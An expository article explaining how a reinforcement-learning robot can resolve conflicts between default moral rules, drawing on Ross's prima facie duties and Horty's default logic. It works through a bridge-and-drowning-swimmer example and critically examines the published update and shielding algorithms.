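# Resolving conflicts between default moral rules through feedback from a human judge

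## Default moral rules, a learning agent and a judge

A default moral rule specifies what an agent should do when a certain fact holds, unless a stronger rule overrides it. "Rescue people who are drowning" and "do not push people off a bridge" are such rules. Machine ethics, the study of how artificial agents can act ethically, must handle cases in which an agent cannot obey two such rules at once. One proposal is to let the agent act and have a judge correct it afterwards. The judge, who may be a person, a committee or a program, names the obligation the agent should have met and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent then uses this correction to set a priority between its rules.

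The proposal comes from a group at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Saarbrücken. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) sets out the formal design. For a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a first version and tested it in simulation. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to almost any kind of agent, including chatbots.

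### Duties that can lose

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross gave the idea of a moral rule that binds by default its best-known form. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, starts from a case in which you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but on the way you could help the victims of a serious accident. Nearly everyone thinks you should break the promise. Immanuel Kant's ethics has trouble explaining why, since on his view the duty to keep promises allows no exception for the duty to relieve distress. G. E. Moore's ethics supports breaking the promise, but only by holding that there is a single duty, to produce the most good, so the promise itself counts for nothing.

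Ross thought that both had simplified too much. You have a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress, and in these circumstances the second is more of a duty than the first. Ross called each of them a *prima facie duty*, meaning a feature of an act that would make it your actual duty if the act had no other morally significant feature. He apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests an appearance that closer inspection may dispel, whereas the duty to keep your promise still counts when another duty outweighs it. You may owe your friend an explanation, and your duty to keep future promises is as strong as ever.

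The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five basic duties in Ross's mature view: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return favours, to do good, and not to harm. None is absolute and any two can collide. A default rule in a machine copies this structure. It links a fact to an obligation, and a stronger rule can override it on one occasion without removing it from the agent's set of rules. (The formal machinery, which decides which rules bind the agent in a given situation, comes from the philosopher John Horty.)

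Ross held that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, and wrote that we would not generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. The robot in the experiments below learned the opposite ranking, putting rescuing people ahead of not pushing them into the water. This does not directly contradict Ross's view, because knocking someone into water is not killing them if the robot can pull them out. But a follower of Ross would want to know how likely that rescue is to succeed before accepting the robot's ranking.

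Ross also denied that there is any principle for getting from the prima facie duties that apply to a verdict on what to do. In his view, we study the situation and form an opinion, which may be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is only half a theory. People can use their judgement for the rest, but a robot needs another source, which in the proposal of Baum and colleagues is the judge.

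### A robot that learns by trial and error

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which Sutton, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, describes as learning by trial and error with only delayed evaluative feedback. Four terms cover most of it, and the example of a delivery robot is enough to explain them.

The *state* is the description of the world at a given moment. For a robot alone on a grid, the square it stands on will do. An *action* is one thing it can do next, such as moving one square left, right, up or down. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, which is a number. Dargasz uses 1 for reaching the delivery square and 0 for everything else. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and learning means finding a policy that brings in as much reward as possible over time. From step $t$ onwards, the quantity to maximise is the expected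 value of

$$\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1}\, r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery on the tenth step is worth about 0.91 at the outset and a delivery on the twentieth about 0.83, so the robot has an incentive to hurry. It does not know the way at first. It tries moves, some of them at random, and keeps adjusting its estimate of how much reward each move leads to.

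Nothing in this reward refers to people, so a robot that learns from it has no incentive to stop if somebody stands on the shortest path.

The designers label each state with the morally relevant facts that hold in it. The label $B$ means "a person is on the bridge", and $D$ means "a person in the water is at risk of drowning". A labelling function maps each state to its set of labels, so a state with someone on the bridge and nobody in the water gets the set $\{B\}$. Default rules depend only on the labels, not on the squares, so a rule learned on one map carries over to another map with the same labels. But the rules cannot respond to anything the labels leave out, such as how long a swimmer can stay afloat.

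The last piece is the *shield*, which comes from research on keeping reinforcement learners safe. A shield prevents the agent from taking forbidden actions. Some shields remove the forbidden actions first and let the agent choose among the rest. Others let the agent choose first and, if the choice is forbidden, replace it with either a safe action or the permissible action the agent most prefers. A moral shield works the same way, except that the agent's moral obligations determine which actions are forbidden.

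Shields suit prohibitions better than tasks. A prohibition such as "Do not push anyone" rules out one or two moves, so the robot can continue its delivery, but a task such as "Rescue the swimmer" requires it to drop the delivery. Baum and colleagues used one shield for both, which in a rescue allows only moves that begin a rescue. Dargasz kept the shield for the prohibition and trained a separate policy for rescuing, which takes control when someone is in the water and the rescue obligation takes priority.

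### The bridge

One example combines all of these parts. A narrow bridge crosses the water between a north shore and a south shore, and a robot has to carry a package from the north shore to a spot on the south shore. People wander about, and some of them cross the bridge. If the robot runs into someone there, that person may fall into the water. People can also fall in by accident. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the robot pulls them out.

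The robot needs two default rules. The push rule (rule 1) applies when a person is on the bridge and forbids the robot to push them off. Baum and colleagues put it as an obligation to wait. The rescue rule (rule 2) applies when a person is in the water and requires the robot to rescue them. With two facts there are four situations:

| Labels | Situation | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| none | Nobody is on the bridge or in the water | Nothing; the robot delivers its package |
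| $B$ | Someone is crossing the bridge | Wait until the way is clear |
| $D$ | Someone is in the water | Leave the delivery and rescue them |
| $B$, $D$ | Someone is crossing and someone is in the water | Both, where the robot can do both |

Both rules are triggered in the last row, but that alone does not make a moral conflict. Baum and colleagues test for a conflict by listing the next moves compatible with each obligation and checking whether any move appears on every list. In their example, the robot stands at the north end of the bridge, a person is on the bridge, and the swimmer is beyond them. The obligation to wait allows the robot to go left, right or up, stand idle, or pull someone out of the water. The rescue has to begin with a move down onto the bridge, which is not on that list, so the robot faces a conflict. If the swimmer were in the square next to the robot, the rescue would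 consist of pulling them out. Waiting allows that move, so there would be no conflict, even though the labels would be the same.

How often conflicts arise therefore depends on the geography and on how strictly one reads the push rule. A robot that must stay off an occupied bridge altogether will face more conflicts than one that must only avoid the occupied square. Dargasz took the second reading for the robot's own behaviour. In 1,000 test episodes, somebody ended up in the water in 631, and the robot detected a conflict in only 44, so a judge who waits for conflicts to arise by themselves will get few chances to teach a ranking.

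The papers use "moral dilemma" in a weak sense, for any case where two moral requirements conflict, whether or not there is a right answer. Intuitions depend on the details. Many people would reach a different verdict if the bridge were low over the water, or if the case involved a strong swimmer or a frail pedestrian.

### Why not write the ranking down?

For two rules, a designer could write the ranking in one line of code. The judge in the experiments was a program with a ranking built in, which is much the same thing. The bridge example shows how the learning works, but not that it is needed.

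The case for learning depends on settings with more rules. Ten default rules make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, and the designer would have to foresee which pairs can conflict and under what facts. Jahn and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot, which a professional code can require to keep confidences. But the chatbot must also respect patients' wishes and intervene when they may hurt themselves, and they argue that no rule book written in advance could cover all the circumstances in which these duties arise. The claim is plausible, especially to readers familiar with professional codes of ethics, but nobody has tested it by writing such a rule book and measuring how it fails.

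Disagreement is the other obstacle. Dargasz points out that no ethical theory is widely accepted, and that the leading ones give different answers in hard cases even when every relevant detail is known. A designer who writes the full ranking settles these questions for everybody in advance. A judge settles them too, but one case at a time, where other people can see the decision and object to it.

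A robot with rules written in advance can get its first conflict right. The "normative supervisor" built by Emery Neufeld and colleagues is a shield that works from such a fixed rule set. A robot that learns from a judge has to make a mistake before it gets any feedback, and a mistake that is harmless in a simulation might hurt someone on a real bridge.

### A number or a reason

A more familiar way to teach a reinforcement learner morals is to put them into the reward. Dargasz gives a simple version for the bridge: 1 for delivering the package, 1 when everyone in the water has been rescued, and −1 for pushing someone in. If the robot knocks the pedestrian into the water, rescues everybody and delivers the package, its total before discounting is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. If it waits and the swimmer drowns, it still gets 1 for delivering the package, so the two outcomes tie. Discounting would then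 break the tie according to how many steps each took, and Dargasz picks the discount factor for technical reasons. The reward therefore implies an answer to the moral question that nobody chose and nobody would find without working out the totals.

Keeping the moral reward separate from the delivery reward makes the trade-off easier to see, but somebody still has to choose the weights that combine them. Baum and colleagues object more broadly that the approach assumes the moral quality of an act can be expressed as a number, and that it leaves the agent without an intelligible justification for what it does.

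Reward and the judge's corrections also differ in what the learner finds out from a single mistake. Reward is *evaluative* feedback, which signals whether past behaviour was good or bad without telling the agent specifically what to do (Gureckis Lab, *intro to rl*). *Instructive* feedback indicates the correct action regardless of what the learner did (Marmara University, *Evaluative Feedback Week #2*). The judge's correction is instructive and also gives a ground. Suppose the robot waits at the bridge while the swimmer is in trouble. After a reward of −1, it needs many more trials to work out whether it should have gone left, gone faster or gone back for the package. "You should have rescued the person, because the person was drowning" gives it both the obligation and the fact behind it. Since the fact is a label, the lesson applies wherever that label appears. People often correct one another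 this way, which is why Baum and colleagues expect humans to find the judge's role easy.

A correction is richer than a reward in some respects, but unlike a reward, it has no size. An agent can learn from rewards that a small delay is slightly bad and a push is very bad, and act on the difference. The robot can't tell from the judge's sentence how much worse the wrong choice was, or whether it would still have been wrong if the swimmer could have held on for another minute.

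The robot has waited, and the judge has told it that it should have rescued the swimmer because the swimmer was drowning. The judge never mentioned the push rule, so it is unclear how this feedback becomes a priority between two rules. It is also unclear whether the resulting priority is good moral reasoning. The robot will accept a ranking from a foolish judge as readily as from a wise one, so the quality of the priority must depend on something other than the judge's say-so. Someone judging from the shore may also not know how long the swimmer would have lasted, or whether the person on the bridge would really have gone in, and it is not obvious what a judge can teach without knowing that.

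## How the agent works out what it ought to do when rules conflict

Before every move, including its decision to wait at the bridge, the robot works out which obligations bind it, given the current facts and the rules it has learned so far. Baum and colleagues took this procedure from John Horty's *default logic*, in which conclusions hold unless something stronger overturns them.

The logic applies to default rules of any kind, including moral ones. Horty introduces it in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* with a bird called Tweety. Birds fly by default, so if you know only that Tweety is a bird, you conclude that Tweety can fly. If you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, you withdraw that conclusion, because the default that penguins don't fly is stronger. Everything you knew before is still true. In ordinary deductive logic, a new premise can add conclusions but never remove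 one. Moral rules need the flexibility of default logic, since news of a drowning swimmer may cancel the obligation to wait even though the pedestrian is still on the bridge.

### Which rules bind

A default theory has three parts, written $\langle W, R, < \rangle$. The *background information* $W$ contains what the agent takes as settled. For the robot, that means the labels of the current state and any statement about which obligations it cannot meet together. $R$ is the set of default rules, each of the form $X \to Y$, where $X$ is the premise and $Y$ the conclusion. The priority order $<$ ranks the rules, and $\delta < \delta'$ means that $\delta'$ is stronger than $\delta$. Some pairs of rules may be unranked. Horty mentions several sources for a ranking, including specificity (the penguin rule covers a narrower class than the bird rule), reliability and authority. The robot's ranking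 comes from the judge's authority. Corrections change $R$ and $<$, while the robot rebuilds $W$ before every move.

A *scenario* $S$ is any subset of the rules that the agent might accept as settling the matter. With two rules there are four scenarios, including the one that contains neither. The agent needs three definitions to find the right one.

A rule is *triggered* when the background information, together with the conclusions of the rules already accepted, implies its premise. With $\vdash$ for "implies",

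$$\text{Triggered}(S) = \{\delta \in R : W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash \text{Prem}(\delta)\}.$$

A rule is *conflicted* when the same material implies the opposite of its conclusion:

$$\text{Conflicted}(S) = \{\delta \in R : W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash \neg\text{Conc}(\delta)\}.$$

And a rule is *defeated* when a stronger triggered rule has a conclusion that rules out its own:

$$\text{Defeated}(S) = \{\delta \in R : \text{some } \delta' \in \text{Triggered}(S) \text{ has } \delta < \delta' \text{ and } W \cup \{\text{Conc}(\delta')\} \vdash \neg\text{Conc}(\delta)\}.$$

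The stronger rule does not have to belong to the scenario. It only has to be triggered.

The *binding* rules are the triggered ones that are neither conflicted nor defeated. A *proper scenario* is one that satisfies

$$S = \text{Binding}(S).$$

This definition is deliberately circular. A scenario is proper if, on the supposition that the agent accepts exactly its rules, those rules and no others bind the agent. Horty calls everything that follows from $W$ together with the conclusions of a proper scenario an *extension*, a set of beliefs that an ideal reasoner might settle on.

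For the robot, Baum and colleagues include $W$ in the definition of defeat, whereas Horty's slides leave it out. Under the slides' definition, a stronger rule defeats a weaker one only if their conclusions logically contradict each other. That is enough for Tweety, since flying contradicts not flying. But waiting does not logically contradict rescuing. They are incompatible only because of where the robot, the pedestrian and the swimmer happen to be, and that information is in $W$. Without $W$ in the definition, the rescue rule could never defeat the push rule, however the judge ranked them.

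Horty also warns that a scenario can pass the test $S = \text{Binding}(S)$ when it should not. For example, a scenario containing the rule "if $A$, then $A$" can pass because the rule supplies its own premise. In other theories no scenario passes, because one rule triggers a stronger rule that defeats it. The robot in the 2024 paper avoids both problems because its rules go from facts to kinds of action, so the conclusion of one rule is never the premise of another.

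The search could still require a lot of computation. Baum and colleagues have the agent test every scenario. Ten rules give 1,024 scenarios, and fifty give more than a quadrillion. If the rules never trigger one another, the agent can skip those whose conditions aren't met, so in practice the amount of computation would depend on how many rules the situation triggers at once.

### How the agent finds a conflict

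The robot finds a conflict by comparing the next moves that each obligation allows. Baum and colleagues identify each obligation $\varphi$ with the set of trajectories, or sequences of moves, that would fulfil it from the current state $s$. The next moves it allows are the first moves of those trajectories, which form the set $T_1^{\varphi}(s)$.

A group of rules conflicts if the current labels $l(s)$ contain all their premises and no single move appears in all their sets:

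$$\text{Conflict}(s) = \Big\{R' \subseteq R : \text{Prem}(R') \subseteq l(s) \ \text{and} \bigcap_{\delta \in R'} T_1^{\text{Conc}(\delta)}(s) = \emptyset \Big\}.$$

For each group of obligations it finds, the agent adds to $W$ the statement that it cannot fulfil them all together. At the bridge, this statement is $\neg(\text{Wait} \wedge \text{Rescue})$.

The test covers only the next move, so its result depends on which trajectories count as a rescue. Suppose the swimmer can hold on for a while and the pedestrian is about to leave the bridge. If a rescue may begin with a short pause, standing idle appears in both sets and there is no conflict. In Baum and colleagues' worked example, a rescue has to begin with a move down, which makes it urgent by definition. Whoever defines these sets therefore settles part of the moral question before anyone ranks the rules. Baum and colleagues assume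 that the sets are given in advance and describe learning them as a challenge for later work.

### The bridge, case by case

Call the push rule $\delta_1 = B \to \text{Wait}$ and the rescue rule $\delta_2 = D \to \text{Rescue}$.

With only a pedestrian on the bridge, $W = \{B\}$. This triggers $\delta_1$ in every scenario and $\delta_2$ in none, and nothing opposes $\delta_1$, so the binding set is always $\{\delta_1\}$. This makes $\{\delta_1\}$ the only proper scenario. With only a swimmer in the water, the same reasoning gives $\{\delta_2\}$.

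Now suppose both facts hold, and the swimmer is close enough for the robot to pull out from where it stands. Both rules bind, and the only proper scenario is $\{\delta_1, \delta_2\}$. Ranking the rules makes no difference here, because a stronger rule defeats a weaker one only if the agent cannot comply with both. A robot that puts rescue first must still avoid pushing the pedestrian whenever it can rescue the swimmer without doing so.

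In the hard case, the swimmer is on the far side of the pedestrian, and $W = \{B, D, \neg(\text{Wait} \wedge \text{Rescue})\}$. The results in the four test scenarios depend on whether the robot has learned to rank the rescue rule higher.

| Scenario tested | Binding rules with no ranking | Binding rules with $\delta_1 < \delta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | $\{\delta_1, \delta_2\}$ | $\{\delta_2\}$ |
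| $\{\delta_1\}$ | $\{\delta_1\}$, so proper | $\emptyset$ |
| $\{\delta_2\}$ | $\{\delta_2\}$, so proper | $\{\delta_2\}$, so proper |
| $\{\delta_1, \delta_2\}$ | $\emptyset$ | $\emptyset$ |

Accepting both rules fails because their conclusions together contradict $W$, which leaves both conflicted. Accepting neither also fails, because the facts still trigger them. Without a ranking, each rule on its own makes a proper scenario, because accepting one leaves the other conflicted and therefore excluded. With the ranking, $\{\delta_1\}$ is no longer proper. The swimmer still triggers the rescue rule even though this scenario leaves it out, and because the rescue rule is stronger and rules out waiting, it defeats the push rule.

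When there are two proper scenarios, the robot picks one at random. Call its pick $S^*$. The shield then lets through the moves that comply with every obligation in it:

$$\text{Shield} = \bigcap_{\delta \in S^*} T_1^{\text{Conc}(\delta)}(s).$$

If the robot draws $\{\delta_1\}$, the shield is {left, right, up, pull out, idle} and blocks only the move down. If it draws $\{\delta_2\}$, the shield is {down}. After the first draw, the robot may take any of the five moves and need not wait at the end of the bridge. In Dargasz's version, it goes left because that brings it closer to its delivery, although the swimmer is still in the water.

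The definitions go wrong if the swimmer is beyond help. No trajectory then counts as a rescue, so the set of first moves is empty and the robot adds $\neg\text{Rescue}$ to $W$. This rightly excludes the rescue rule as conflicted, since nobody is obliged to do the impossible. But the drowning swimmer still triggers the rule, and the judge has ranked it above the push rule. Adding Rescue to a $W$ that already contains $\neg\text{Rescue}$ gives a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, including $\neg\text{Wait}$. The push rule therefore counts as defeated by a duty the robot cannot perform, so no rule binds and the robot is free to walk into the pedestrian. A designer could easily fix this by letting only performable obligations defeat others, but the formulas Baum and colleagues print don't include that condition.

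### Constraints and goals

Dargasz has the robot learn which moves comply with an obligation, rather than assuming that someone has listed them in advance. How the robot learns this depends on whether the obligation is a prohibition, which Dargasz calls a *moral constraint*, or a task, called a *moral goal*.

Dargasz has another argument for treating them separately. Safe reinforcement learning tries to guarantee that something bad never happens, and the rescue could be described as a ban on letting anyone drown. But a zero-tolerance ban on both pushing and drowning may forbid every available move when the two conflict. Dargasz also imagines swimmers who can't get out by themselves but never drown. The robot should pull them out eventually, but it hasn't failed at any particular moment, because it could still do so later. A shield that blocks forbidden moves can't enforce such a duty.

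For a constraint $\varphi$, the complying moves are those that a learned model considers safe enough:

$$T_1^{\varphi}(s) = \text{safe}^{\varphi}(s).$$

In the prototype, Dargasz trained a network to find the move most likely to knock someone off the bridge. The shield selects the robot's highest-ranked move among those the network doesn't flag. This works only if at most one move in any state is dangerous, so a robot with one person in front of it on the bridge and another behind could still knock one of them off.

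For a goal, a second network learns a policy $\pi_\varphi$ from a reward for getting everybody out of the water. Dargasz thinks the robot owes its best effort, since a quicker rescue is morally better than a slower one, and therefore counts only the policy's own choice as compliance:

$$T_1^{\varphi}(s) = \{\pi_\varphi(s)\}.$$

The priority order resolves the conflict between rescuing and pushing, so this reward does not have to weigh one against the other. When the chosen scenario contains a goal, the agent follows that goal's policy. Otherwise, it keeps following the shielded delivery policy.

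Dargasz proves that the rescue policy, once in control, cannot break a constraint in the same scenario. If the policy's move violated another obligation in the scenario, the two obligations would have no move in common. The agent would have recorded them as incompatible, both would be conflicted, and the scenario would not have been proper. The proof is correct, but it concerns the sets of moves that the networks have learned. If the safety network misjudges a collision, the robot can still push someone in without contradicting the theorem.

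Reducing a goal to one move also creates conflicts that a robot willing to take a slower route would avoid. Suppose the fastest route to the swimmer runs through the pedestrian, and a detour over a second, empty bridge takes two moves longer. The policy picks the fast route and the safety network rejects it, so the robot finds a conflict. If it ranks rescue first, it then drops the push rule and goes through the pedestrian, although the detour might have saved the swimmer without hurting anyone. Under the original definition, which admits every trajectory that counts as a rescue, the robot could have found the detour. Dargasz's version makes the definition of rescuing learnable, but it no longer counts a slightly slower route as rescuing.

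### Three rules or more

The argument for teaching a ranking of rules depends on agents that have many rules, but the logic works less well for those agents than it does in the bridge example.

Suppose three rules are triggered. The top-ranked rule allows the agent to go left or stand idle, the middle one to stand idle or go up, and the bottom one to go left or up. Any two of these rules have a move in common, but no move satisfies all three, so the agent records that it can't fulfil them all. The ranking has no effect, however, because defeat is a relation between two rules, and no rule here excludes another on its own. Each pair of rules forms a proper scenario, and if the three pairs are equally likely, the agent discards its most important rule one time in three.

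Another set of three rules shows how a rule can be defeated for no good reason. Suppose the top rule allows the robot only to go left or stand idle, the middle rule allows it only to go up, and the bottom rule allows it only to go left. The top rule defeats the middle rule, but the middle rule is still triggered, so it defeats the bottom rule even though the robot won't follow the middle rule. Only the top rule binds, so the robot may stand idle, although going left would have satisfied both the top and bottom rules.

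Other ways of applying a ranking avoid this. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) compare three of them in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*. The first, Greedy, repeatedly adds the strongest applicable rule that does not contradict what it has already accepted. It would keep the top and bottom rules here. But Greedy gives an odd result in their main example. A captain orders a corporal to turn on the heating in winter. A major, who outranks the captain, orders the corporal to keep the window shut in winter. A colonel, who outranks them both, orders the corporal to have the window open whenever the heating is on. Under Greedy, the corporal turns the heating on and keeps the window shut, which disobeys the colonel. Under the second method, Reduction, the corporal turns the heating on and opens the window, and Horty's definitions give the same result. The third, Optimization, requires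 only that the corporal keep the window shut.

So even with a complete ranking, somebody has to choose a procedure for applying it before the agent can work out what it should do. Judging by the example of the three officers' orders, reasonable people could choose differently. Dargasz notes that agents of this kind aren't tied to Horty's formalism, although Jahn and colleagues kept it for their broader design. With only the push rule and the rescue rule, the choice of procedure makes little difference, since neither rule can trigger the other and there is no third rule.

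### Two meanings of "ought"

What ought the robot to do if it has no ranking and two proper scenarios? Horty's standard example of this kind is about belief. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. By default, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, so there are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. If the Quaker rule has priority, only the pacifist conclusion remains, according to the review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

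Horty considers three ways a reasoner can respond when conflicting rules have no priority between them. It can pick an extension arbitrarily, accept whatever is in *some* extension, or accept only what is in *every* extension. For beliefs, Horty calls the second option crazy, since it would have the reasoner believe that Nixon both was and wasn't a pacifist. Obligations are different, because a person can be subject to two demands that cannot both be met.

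In the bridge example, the "some" condition gives the robot two obligations, to wait and to rescue, and it fails to meet one of them whatever it does. This is the *conflict account*. Under the "every" condition, neither obligation holds by itself, because each is missing from one of the extensions. Both extensions support "wait or rescue", and the robot meets that obligation by doing either. This is the *disjunctive account*.

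Baum and colleagues swap the definitions of the two accounts, and Dargasz repeats the slip. Both texts attach "each extension" to the conflict account and "any extension" to the disjunctive one. Horty's slides don't use these names, but they leave little doubt that the "some" condition is the one that yields two opposed oughts. The papers also adopt the disjunctive account and describe the robot as obliged to fulfil one consistent set of obligations or another, which follows from the "every" condition. Under the definition as printed, the robot would be obliged to fulfil both. The slip does not affect the robot's behaviour, since the algorithm never computes an "ought" of either kind. It picks a scenario and builds the shield from it.

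The disjunctive obligation "wait or rescue" rules out none of the robot's six possible moves at this step, because five comply with waiting and the sixth begins the rescue. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, object to cautious reasoning about norms on roughly these grounds, arguing that it discards viable obligations too early. The bridge example supports their objection. But the "some" condition doesn't help the robot choose either, since it leaves two obligations in place and no way to decide between them, so on both accounts the draw determines what the robot does.

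The accounts do differ over how to judge the robot afterwards. If it waits and the swimmer drowns, then on the conflict account it broke an obligation, and somebody may owe the family an explanation or compensation. On the disjunctive account it did everything it ought to have done. The conflict account is closer to how most people react to such cases, and to Ross's view that an outweighed duty still gives reason for regret or amends.

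### What a random choice means

Dargasz defends the draw by pointing to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The robot has to do something, which is a good argument for choosing, but a fixed rule such as "take the lower-numbered scenario" would also prevent the deadlock.

A better argument for choosing at random is that it keeps the robot's own task out of the decision. If the robot broke ties by expected reward, it would tend to honour whichever obligation was better for its delivery. A random draw avoids this bias, although the delivery policy still picks among the moves the shield allows.

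The random draw treats a missing priority in the robot's reason theory as a tie. People often accept a lottery between equal claims, for instance when two swimmers are in trouble and there is time to reach only one. But a missing priority may also mean that nobody can compare the two obligations, and early in training it usually means that nobody has taught the robot a ranking yet. The draw also ignores the stakes, because it assigns chances to scenarios rather than to the people affected. If a third rule conflicts with both of the others, the chance of following each of the original two falls from a half to a third, however much or little the third rule protects.

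A designer could tell an untaught robot to stop and call for help, or to follow Ross and favour the duty not to harm. At the bridge, a robot that stands idle has in effect followed the push rule, so stopping is not neutral. Favouring one duty builds in a ranking that the judge was supposed to provide. Even so, a provisional ranking that a judge can overturn looks safer than a coin toss when a wrong first guess could kill someone.

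The draw also has a practical flaw. In both Baum and colleagues' algorithm and Dargasz's, the robot draws again before every move. If the odds are even and nobody intervenes, the chance that it keeps waiting through three moves of the same conflict is one in eight. It may also start a rescue, draw the push rule on the next move and turn back. Each move would comply with one of its obligations, yet it could end up fulfilling neither. A person who tosses a coin in a hard case normally sticks with the result, and the robot would need to remember its last draw to do the same.

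Baum and colleagues describe a robot that draws $\{\delta_1\}$ as choosing to prioritise the reason for waiting. That description is generous, because the priority order is still empty and the next draw may go the other way. An engineer who later inspected the robot's reasoning would find the push rule among its binding obligations, exactly as if a judge had ranked it first. The pedestrian on the bridge was a genuine reason to wait, but only chance explains why the robot waited instead of going to the swimmer.

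## How one correction from the judge changes the priority order

When the judge corrects the robot for waiting at the bridge, the robot uses its memory to identify the rules it was following when it waited. It then interprets the correction to mean that the rescue rule outranks those rules.

### What the judge reports

Baum and colleagues define the judge as a *partial function*, which is a function that has no value for some of its inputs:

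$$\text{MoralJudge} : S \times \mathcal{P}(L) \times A \rightharpoonup \Phi \times L .$$

The judge function takes as input the state in which the robot acted, the morally relevant facts that held there, and the robot's move. It returns a correction $(\varphi, X)$, where $\varphi$ is the obligation the robot failed to meet and $X$ is the fact that grounded it. If the robot met its obligations, the function is undefined and the robot receives no correction. Jahn and colleagues use nearly the same interface, but their judge can also criticise a longer course of action.

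When the judge is a program, it applies its own rules to the facts and lists the obligations that bound the robot. If the robot's move broke any of them, the program sends back one that it broke and the reason for that obligation. Baum and colleagues assume that the list never contains incompatible obligations, so the judge must have settled any conflict in advance. If the judge ranks rescue first, for example, the list at the bridge contains only the obligation to rescue.

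The judge assesses the robot's moves but cannot see its reasons for them. Suppose a robot that has learned no rules stands at the north end of the bridge with its package. It moves down onto the bridge because that is its delivery route. The rescue begins with the same move, so the judge doesn't object, even though the robot would have made that move if nobody had been drowning. The judge can object a few moves later if the robot walks past the swimmer. But this format gives the judge no way to tell a robot that it made the right move for the wrong reason, which is awkward for a method meant to produce agents that act for the right reasons.

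### The update, line by line

The robot starts out with no rules and no ranking. After each correction $(\varphi, X)$, it runs four lines, given here in Dargasz's version:

$$\delta_{\text{new}} := X \to \varphi$$

$$R := R \cup \{\delta_{\text{new}}\}$$

$$< \;:=\; < \cup\, \{\delta < \delta_{\text{new}} : \delta \in S^*\}$$

$$< \;:=\; <^{+}$$

The robot turns the correction into a default rule and adds it to its set of rules if it isn't already there. It then ranks this rule above every rule in $S^*$, the proper scenario it had chosen when it made the criticised move.

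The last line takes the *transitive closure*, which adds every ranking that follows from a chain of others. Suppose the robot has separate rules for rescuing children, adults and dogs, and the judge has taught it to put children before adults and adults before dogs. The closure adds that children come before dogs. The algorithm of Baum and colleagues lacks this line, and without it the robot would choose at random between a child and a dog, because one rule can defeat another only if the order ranks that specific pair. However, the closure also makes the robot act on a comparison no judge has made. Few people would object in this example, but the inference is riskier where a judge's priorities shift with the circumstances.

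At the bridge, the robot knows both rules, $\delta_1$ (push) and $\delta_2$ (rescue), and has not ranked them. One correction takes it through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Priority order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | $B$ and $D$ hold, and no move meets both obligations | empty |
| Draw | The robot picks $S^* = \{\delta_1\}$ over $\{\delta_2\}$ | empty |
| Move | The shield blocks only the move down, and the robot stands idle | empty |
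| Judgement | Only moving down would begin the rescue, so the judge returns (Rescue, $D$) | empty |
| Rule | $D \to \text{Rescue}$ is $\delta_2$, which the robot already has | empty |
| Ranking | The robot puts $\delta_2$ above everything in $\{\delta_1\}$ | $\delta_1 < \delta_2$ |
| Closure | There is no chain to complete | $\delta_1 < \delta_2$ |

From then on, the robot heads for the swimmer whenever this conflict arises. If the judge reacts at once, the mistake delays the rescue by a single step.

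A person who reviews the footage the next morning can teach the same ranking, provided the robot recorded which rule it drew at each move. Without that record, the robot might match the correction to a later move, when it had drawn the rescue rule. The rescue rule would then be ranked above itself, and the robot would learn nothing about pushing.

### How fast the robot learns

If the robot happens to pick the rescue rule, it does what the judge wants, the judge stays silent, and the priority order remains empty. Because the robot learns the ranking only when it picks the wrong rule and the judge corrects it, it can get the conflict right several times in a row and still choose at random the next time.

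With two proper scenarios and an even draw, it makes the mistake half the time. The probability that it still has no ranking after $n$ conflicts is therefore

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n},$$

which is about 3 per cent after five conflicts and 0.1 per cent after ten. On average the robot needs two conflicts, and it always makes exactly one mistake. Strictly speaking, $n$ counts draws. A conflict that lasts for several moves gives the robot several chances to go wrong, and the judge several chances to correct it.

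All this assumes that the judge watches every move. If the judge sees only one conflict in ten, which seems more realistic for a person, the robot needs twenty conflicts on average to learn the ranking and gets ten of them wrong. Conflicts can also be rare. Dargasz's robot received feedback for 100 episodes, which were meant to include some conflicts. If conflicts had come up only as often as in the later tests (44 in 1,000 episodes), with one random choice per conflict, the robot would have had about an 11 per cent chance of finishing without learning the ranking.

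One correction is enough to teach a robot a ranking because one rule either outranks another or doesn't, so one mistaken correction is enough to teach it the wrong ranking. If a judge accidentally gives the opposite verdict in one conflict out of a hundred, about one robot in a hundred will learn the reverse ranking first. The algorithm never deletes a ranking, so a later correction can only add the right ranking alongside the wrong one.

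If the robot meets its first conflict before it has learned the rescue rule, it is certain to follow the push rule, since it has no other. The judge's first correction then supplies both the rescue rule and its rank.

### Rankings without a conflict

This shortcut goes wrong when the two duties are compatible. Neither Baum and colleagues nor Dargasz discusses such cases, but running the published algorithm by hand produces the error.

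Suppose the robot knows only the push rule. A pedestrian is crossing the bridge, and a swimmer is struggling in the square next to the robot. The robot could pull the swimmer out without going near the bridge. Its only proper scenario is $\{\delta_1\}$, which permits it to go left, towards its delivery, so it does. The judge objects that it should have rescued the swimmer, because the swimmer was drowning. The robot adds the rescue rule, as the judge wanted. It also ranks the rescue rule above the push rule, although pulling the swimmer out would have complied with both and the judge never compared them.

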